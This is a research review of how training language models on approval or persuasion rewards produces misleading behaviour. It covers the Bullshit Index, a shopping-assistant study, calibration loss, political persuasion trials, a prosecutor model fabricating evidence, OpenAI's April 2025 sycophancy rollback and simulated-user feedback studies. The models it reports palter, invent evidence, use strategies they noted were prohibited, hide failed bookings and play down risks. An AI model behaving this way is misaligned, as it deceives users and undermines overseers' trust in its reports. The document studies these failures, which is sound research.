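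When a model admits that it cannot find something in a document, the rater sees a failure, but a rater who hasn't read the document can't tell a confident wrong guess from a correct answer. If answers are either right or wrong and raters either accept or reject them, overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Wen and colleagues measured a related quantity, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, and it rose in all three of their setups.

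The theory identifies an incentive but does not measure how often models act on it. It assumes that raters form a definite belief about everything that might have happened and weigh the possibilities consistently, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Their experiments used tiny simulated environments and synthetic raters. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. An altered version found it in three when given exact information about what the rater saw and believed, which developers do not have for real raters. In the fourth, even with that information, the ratings were not enough to tell good behaviour from bad.

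In this theory, behavior is deceptive if the rater's overestimation and the apparent value both rise, even if the agent does not intend to deceive. The theory does assume that the agent knows what happened, so an agent that hides a failed installation is withholding something it has grounds to believe. But the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had usually seen too little of the story to know the answer, so most of its persuasive errors were guesses and did not withhold a known truth.

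## Does the model lose track of the truth, or stop reporting it?

The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was mostly guessing, but a model can also have the right answer and give a different one. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure what a model treats as true separately from what it tells the user.

### Lying and indifference to truth

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit in a 1986 essay, *On Bullshit*. A liar tries to lead the listener away from what he thinks is true, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and chooses it for its effect. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, but the bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is really doing. Bullshit can therefore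 be true, since a salesman who tells every customer that a vacuum cleaner has the filter they want will sometimes be right.

Philosophers disagree about whether the term "bullshit" applies to chatbots. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that it does, because these programs cannot care about truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks like statements of fact. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's motives. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

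In *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu also deny that models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. They attribute the intent to the designers, who made a system that impresses people without taking care that it is right. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the terms "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think these metaphors, all borrowed from human minds, don't help explain why chatbots get facts wrong.

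*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study from Princeton and Berkeley, treats a language model's indifference to truth as a matter of degree, which means training could increase it. The study describes a model as having an "effective belief", its internal representation of the facts, and an "effective intent", the outcome it prioritises. Researchers can then ask how closely a model's claims follow its effective beliefs without settling whether it has beliefs in the human sense.

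### The Bullshit Index

For each statement, the researchers record two things. One is p, the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when they ask it directly. The other is y, which is 1 if the model told the user that the statement is true and 0 if it told the user that it is false. The index is

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y:

r = (average p where y = 1 − average p where y = 0) / sd(p) × √(q(1 − q))

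and q is the share of statements that the model claimed were true. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

Suppose customers ask four assistants whether each of six televisions has an 8K screen. All four assistants have the same beliefs but answer differently.

| Belief that the screen is 8K | Honest | Lying | Indifferent | Eager |
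|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 80% | yes | no | no | yes |
| 70% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 30% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 20% | no | yes | no | yes |
| 10% | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Correlation r** | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.58 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.42 |

The honest assistant's average belief is 0.8 where it says yes and 0.2 where it says no. The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.311 and q is 0.5, so r = 0.6 / 0.311 × 0.5 = 0.96. The liar's claims depend on its beliefs just as closely, so it gets the same low index, but its negative correlation distinguishes it from the honest assistant.

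The eager assistant answers yes whenever it estimates at least a 20% chance that yes is correct. Its beliefs fully determine its claims, yet its index is 0.42. A rise in the index can therefore mean that a model has begun making claims without regard to its beliefs, or only that it now answers yes at a lower estimated probability.

### A shopping assistant

In the study's Marketplace test, a customer choosing among three products sees only their prices. The assistant also sees a list of each product's features, with some marked "not specified". The customer asks which products have a feature they need. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, listing that feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product. A cheap product with the right feature pleases the customer most, so the assistant can gain the most approval by claiming that the cheapest one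 has it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two assistants, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 comparisons of shopping conversations. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. The researchers call this RLHF, although no person supplied the ratings.

The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| What the list showed | Claimed the feature was present, before → after training | Described the list correctly, before → after training |
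|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Averaged over the three versions, the share of correct descriptions fell from 71% to 44%. The figures for Llama 2 7B were similar. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating increased by 48%, to more than 80%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

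*Machine Bullshit* reports that training increased false or unfounded claims more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. That is true in percentage points, but relative to the starting rate, the increase was larger for absent features (nearly sixfold) than for unspecified ones (fourfold).

The assistants also did more paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one and said the cheaper one cost $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model with an unspecified filter as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", and praised its cord and bagless design.

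To estimate the harm, the researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it, with 0 for buying nothing. Before training, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 points lower, and unsupported claims with a score 0.58 points lower. After training, these differences were 0.89 and 0.53, making paltering the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language studied. These are statistical associations, so they don't prove that paltering caused all of the loss.

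Liang and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 8B with DPO on the same kind of immediate feedback and tested it in a study with 200 participants, some of whom used another assistant trained on feedback given with hindsight. Those who used the version trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

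### Is it knowledge or commitment that falls?

*Machine Bullshit* infers that the assistants became less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. After training, the association between the feature list and the assistants' claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure belief, the study asked the assistant separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to answering yes. After training, the assistants claimed much more often that a feature was present even when this probability was low.

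The inference is most convincing for absent features, because the assistant had the relevant fact in its prompt and seldom claimed the opposite before training. If training had damaged its ability to read the list, its directly stated beliefs should have become as favorable as its claims, but they did not.

The case is weaker for unspecified features, where the only fact the model could withhold was that the list didn't mention them. The belief question allowed only yes or no, so an assistant that recognised the gap couldn't say so, and its probability may mean little. The increase in claims at low belief also fits the eager assistant in the example above. If that explanation is right, training lowered the amount of evidence the model needed before saying yes, but its claims still depended on its beliefs. A customer would be misled either way, but the index doesn't show which happened.

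The measured belief is also the model's answer to a question, and training may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions as well as how it talks to customers. Researchers can test for hidden knowledge more directly with probes of internal activity, which they have applied to claims fabricated during persuasion training.

The index is even harder to interpret on BullshitEval, the study's own benchmark of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants recommend products or give advice. GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o mini 0.952. The researchers used only scenarios that disclosed a drawback, and asked whether the model believed in that drawback. Its beliefs probably varied little, and the index relies on a correlation, which can't be measured without variation. Even a model that nearly always disclosed the drawback could therefore have scored close to 1, which would suggest almost total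 indifference to the truth. The published correlations also don't match the scores. By the study's formula, the −0.48 listed for GPT-4o mini would give an index of 0.52.

The setting also matters because, in Marketplace, pleasing the customer conflicts with informing them, and the training reward came before the customer could discover a false claim. Such a conflict can increase misleading language even without further training. When the researchers told existing models to serve both the user and a company's interests, unsupported claims increased by 26.1% in GPT-4o mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

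Training had much smaller effects outside the shopping conversations. Paltering increased by 57.8% in Marketplace, but by only 7.9% on BullshitEval and 4.1% on a set of political questions. On TrustLLM, a general benchmark, Liang and colleagues found that the average score for avoiding fabricated content fell from 0.44 to 0.43. The assistants had trained only on shopping conversations, so these figures show how far the behavior spread to other tasks, not what would happen if developers trained for approval on those tasks directly. The two trained models are also small and old by current standards, and a more capable model might be better at either honesty or concealment.

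An LLM judge, o3-mini, decided which answers contained paltering and the other kinds of misleading language. The researchers checked it against 1,200 people, ten of whom judged each answer for each kind. The people hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority in 70% of cases for paltering and 90% for unsupported claims. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning and agreed with it about 90% of the time, but the reasoning may have swayed them. The figures for claims about product features are more reliable than those for paltering, because the researchers could check the claims against a known list.

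### Confidence before and after training

We can infer a model's beliefs from its probabilities only if those probabilities still reflect its beliefs after training. Post-training, which is all training after next-word prediction, often makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards. Its average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, and RLHF greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model appeared to know as much as before, but its probabilities had become a poorer guide to when it was right.

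In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found a similar pattern for open-ended answers. They asked each model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models, trained only to predict the next word, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but versions tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated.

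One explanation for base models' calibration is that next-word prediction penalises misplaced confidence. If a base model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so training should correct the mismatch. But base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training is not the only thing that can disrupt calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's RLHF-trained chat version more than those of the base version.

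Calibration can worsen even when training rewards only correct answers. Suppose that on some type of question, a model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and these are the true odds. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If each correct answer receives a reward of 1, the average reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. It is then right 60% of the time, but it gives that answer a probability of 100%, which no longer reflects the uncertainty. Overconfident probabilities alone are therefore not evidence that training has lowered the priority of truth.

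*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but left the model overconfident, and DPO had a similar effect. The model had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so SFT had repaired a loss of calibration. This suggests the model still had much of the information needed to judge its reliability, although the repair used training data from the same tasks as the test.

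Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3 8B through each stage of its training. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%.

| Training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
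| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors became 13.5 times as common, largely because the model was confident far more often. Most of its confident answers were right, but a calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5% of its confident answers, and only the base model met that standard. DPO accounted for 363 of the 789 additional errors, so more than half came from SFT and from training on tasks with checkable answers.

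The study does not settle whether accuracy fell. For Mistral 7B, one table shows accuracy dropping from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models retained the right answer internally. In more than a third of Mistral 7B's confident errors, the correct token was not even among the 50 the model ranked most likely. Probes of its internal activity did not find the correct answer either. These errors seem to combine missing knowledge with overconfidence. The shopping assistant's false claims about absent features are different, because the correct information was in its prompt.

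Users rarely see these probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish them from the confidence a model states in words and the doubt it shows by hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly in another, and after instruction tuning, stated confidence is sometimes more accurate than the underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders therefore can't tell from those reports whether the calibration loss that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 persists in newer commercial models.

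## What happens when persuasion itself is the target?

Raters usually give truth some weight when they compare answers. Several research teams have removed that weight by rewarding a model only for changing someone's mind or getting them to choose its answer. These experiments are a limiting case of preference training, in which the rating depends only on how convincing an answer is. In the 16-answer example, setting the weight on truth to zero makes the average change in truth 1.77 × ρ, so truth rises if the more persuasive answers tend to be truer and falls if they tend to be less true.

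### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that did not have the conversation.

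The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version with web search scored the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Of these claims, 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. On a sample of claims, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling with persuasion as the reward. For two Llama models, this method added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

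When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points, while persuasion rose by only 0.26, which could be chance. Accuracy fell only when the researchers selected replies for their predicted effect on the listener.

Selection made less difference to commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

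### More claims, more errors

Each model in the study also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

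The extra claims were less reliable. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If we take the counts as 25 and 10, the model made about 15.5 true and 9.5 false claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with 7.8 true and 2.2 false ones otherwise. The number of true claims roughly doubled, while the number of false ones more than quadrupled. Whether truth got worse therefore depends on whether we measure the share of true claims or their number. The study did not establish why accuracy fell, but a model may run out of solid facts on a topic and start using doubtful ones.

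Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition in the study produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested the role of volume more directly. Models using the same facts-and-evidence strategy were more persuasive than champion debaters. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.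 The models became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received coaching. Because the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, it can't isolate the effect of the claims. But of the qualities participants rated, argument strength and how much they had learned fell most.

Newer models may make even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave a GPT-5.6 model the facts-and-evidence instruction and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 across conditions in the 2025 study.

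### Does falsehood itself persuade?

Accuracy could fall because false claims are more convincing than true ones, or because making more claims produces more false ones as a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the by-product explanation. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but persuasion did not increase (it fell by 0.73 points, which could be chance). This is a weak test because the instruction added so few false claims. However, they also compared all the conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims made messages more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims.

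In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' sense of having learned a lot. Participants' judgments of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. A reward based on such listeners' responses is the same for a true claim as for a false one that sounds equally good. That indifference to truth is closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to lying.

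A persuasive model can also be accurate. Accuracy varied widely between the models in the 2026 experiments, and some made a larger share of accurate claims than the human persuaders did. Something other than the listeners' reactions must have kept those models accurate, such as their knowledge or the rest of their training.

People can become harder to persuade when they know what a chatbot is for. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 people, the chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points when participants received no warning and by 13.1 when it was labeled as an AI. The shift was only 6.3 points when they also saw its instructions to argue for a particular position and conceal that aim. The warning made people argue back more, but this kind of general suspicion can lead people to discount true claims along with false ones.

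### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

In open political debate, it can be hard to say whether a model made something up. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. One language model played the prosecutor and another the juror. Anything the prosecutor presented as evidence counted as a fabrication if it had no basis in the list.

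In one case from 1804, Francis Smith is accused of murdering Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The evidence includes weeks of rumours about the ghost and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothes. One claim the researchers identified as a fabrication was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

The prosecutor and juror exchanged three rounds of messages, and after each round the juror stated a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was

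final probability − initial probability + a small bonus for following the required format

Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, training increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger, so the juror ended at about 96% in both cases. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of games against a neutral juror who began at 50%.

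Fabrication also increased in selling a house and giving nutrition advice, two settings the models had not been trained on. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings.

Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. They had a language model label 8,800 games using a list of 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they classed as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. Because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts and models are generally more persuasive, they removed the average effect of each case and each setup before correlating the use of a strategy with the juror's final belief.

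Misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence, and directly pressing the juror to change their belief ("I urge you to update your belief") were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts. These three strategies, all misaligned, were also the ones that training had increased the most. But acceptable strategies such as logical argument were associated with larger shifts too. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of raising the juror's belief, so training could favour whichever were easiest to find.

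These results seem to conflict with the political experiments, where an instruction to fabricate did not help, possibly because a model discussing politics can draw on everything it has read, while a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can only add more by inventing it. The juror was also a language model, and models may be poor stand-ins for people here. A paper by Bozdag and colleagues (2026) describes that weakness in its title, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. The juror was the same Qwen model that identified the fabrications when it served as auditor, yet it still rewarded the prosecutor for messages that contained them.

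### Can the prosecutor recognise its own inventions?

A prosecutor that invents evidence might be lying, or it might have lost track of what is on the evidence list. To find out, Wei and colleagues saved versions of each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each version, then asked every version whether each claim was true of the case. They first asked with only the case and the evidence in view. They also asked while the model was acting as prosecutor mid-trial, by having the judge interrupt to demand a truthful answer.

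Further training made the model accept more of the same fabrications as true, but it also made the model's own fabrications easier to recognise. All versions of the model made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications are hallucinations, which the model takes to be real evidence, and others are deception. Training seems to have damaged the model's ability to recognize the truth as well as its reporting of it. In *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, the shopping assistants' separately stated beliefs stayed more accurate than their sales talk. But Wei and colleagues' probe, like that study's belief measure, relies on the model's own answers, which training may also have changed. Asking the question outside the trial reduces this problem but may not remove it.

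### Guidance, penalties and detection

Wei and colleagues next tried to stop the fabrication, first by adding definitions of all the acceptable and misaligned strategies to the prosecutor's prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning on 614 clean example games worked better, with reductions of 45% and 16% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the examples.

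Most of this benefit wore off during reinforcement learning, although the models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat better than the rest. In some games, the prosecutor correctly noted in its written reasoning which strategies its instructions prohibited, but used them anyway in its message to the juror, and training rewarded it for doing so.

The researchers then changed the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. Inventing evidence now increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger.

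Persuasion improved less, though, with the shift in the juror's belief growing by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% in the original runs, which used a simpler prompt and no penalty. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples improved the trade-off. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72% and 60%, while persuasion grew by 31% and 49%. This made the small models comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on both measures.

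The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because it counted each type of strategy once per game, so six fabricated claims drew the same penalty as one. The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement may reflect messages the auditor missed.

To address the loss of recognition, the last remedy Wei and colleagues tried was training the prosecutor to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence while still rewarding persuasion. The examples included reworded real items and false ones that differed from the record in a single detail, so that the model could not rely on length or style. The model became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty, by contrast, improved the model's conduct without making it much better at detection.

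This result bears on the claim that a model stops reporting what it has grounds to believe. Before the detection training, ignorance could explain part of the fabrication. Afterwards, the model could identify invented evidence when asked, but it kept inventing it. Lack of knowledge is therefore no longer a good explanation, though this doesn't prove deliberate lying, because the model may not apply that ability while it writes.

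### Sales pitches, campaigns and posts

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a reward closer to an ordinary preference rating, because its audience chose between two messages. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a political candidate or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each picked the message they preferred and explained why. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the winning message. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's explanations. GPT-4o checked new messages against the original product description, biography or article.

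The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Qwen3 8B: wins against its untrained version | Qwen3 8B: messages with false content | Llama 3.1 8B: wins against its untrained version | Llama 3.1 8B: messages with false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

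False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, where the article said at least 78.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation. The changes are small partly because each winner came from only two candidates, so the optimisation pressure was low. By contrast, Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation.

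The link between winning and falsehood is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes from Llama with a rise in disinformation from Qwen. The largest relative rise in misleading sales pitches, 57%, was in a Qwen model whose win rate had barely changed. False content can therefore increase without making a model more successful.

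Real people shared the simulated customers' preference, at least in sales. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers.

### What carries over to preference training

The size of these effects does not carry over to training on ordinary ratings. Most of the models were told to win an argument for an assigned position and got no reward for truth, whereas ordinary ratings give truth some weight. The prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study were also rewarded unusually well for fabrication, because the juror's belief could rise almost to certainty.

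The listeners' inability to tell true claims from false ones probably does carry over. Participants in the political experiments resembled users who ask about something they don't know, and they felt better informed when they were given more claims, whether or not the claims were true. Raters who prefer detailed, specific answers and don't check them could likewise reward a model for making more claims regardless of their truth, even if nobody intends to train it to persuade. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who accepted arguments with invented quotations, may be an example.

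However, training on preference pairs does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Some texts came from a Llama model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments, and others from the same model after further training with a relative of DPO. For this second stage, the chosen argument in each pair had changed readers' minds more than the rejected one. The fine-tuning increased the shift in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version of the model, but the preference training added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

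This result may reflect the experiment more than preference training. In the same study, texts by GPT-4 persuaded no better than neutral text, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, a single message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues' measure may have been too insensitive to detect a small gain. They also did not report whether the texts became less accurate.

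The evidence closest to ordinary commercial training comes from two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 study. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The gain in persuasion was much larger than the average gain from using the researchers' own reward model on commercial systems, and the drop in accuracy was much larger than the one that reward model caused in the Llama models. The two versions were probably similar in size, so the likely cause is OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can tell whether user ratings, some other reward or new training data made the difference. Both versions were also following instructions to persuade, so the figures don't measure how accurately they answer ordinary questions.

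## What has happened in systems used by the public?

In April 2025, a month after releasing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, OpenAI updated the model again. The update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. This time OpenAI explained part of the training, and its two statements are probably the most detailed public account of problems caused by training a commercial chatbot on user ratings.

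### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

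OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal consists of or how much weight each signal carried, but an invented example shows the effect of changing the weights. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, it wins by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so training favours flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

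Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking measures such as their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

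OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

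OpenAI knows what it changed in training but is less certain what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may all have contributed in combination, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two statements reports training the same update with and without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to isolate that signal's effect. In the earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and the model therefore gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither statement includes measurements of accuracy, so the case is evidence about the model's agreeableness, not about how many false statements it made.

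User ratings failed twice in this case. They probably helped make the model sycophantic when they were used as a training signal, and their results in the A/B test helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The second failure is unsurprising, because a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a separate gold score revealed the decline while the proxy score kept rising. OpenAI's closest equivalent to the gold score was the unease of its expert testers, which it overruled.

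OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and hallucination (making up facts), as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, run some trials with volunteers and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had said in its earlier statement that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but it can reflect consequences that users don't yet know about when they rate a response. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, for example, ratings fell once buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

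### Training on the approval of simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what can happen when user ratings are the only reward. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, not a comparison between two.

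| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead and having a good experience | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
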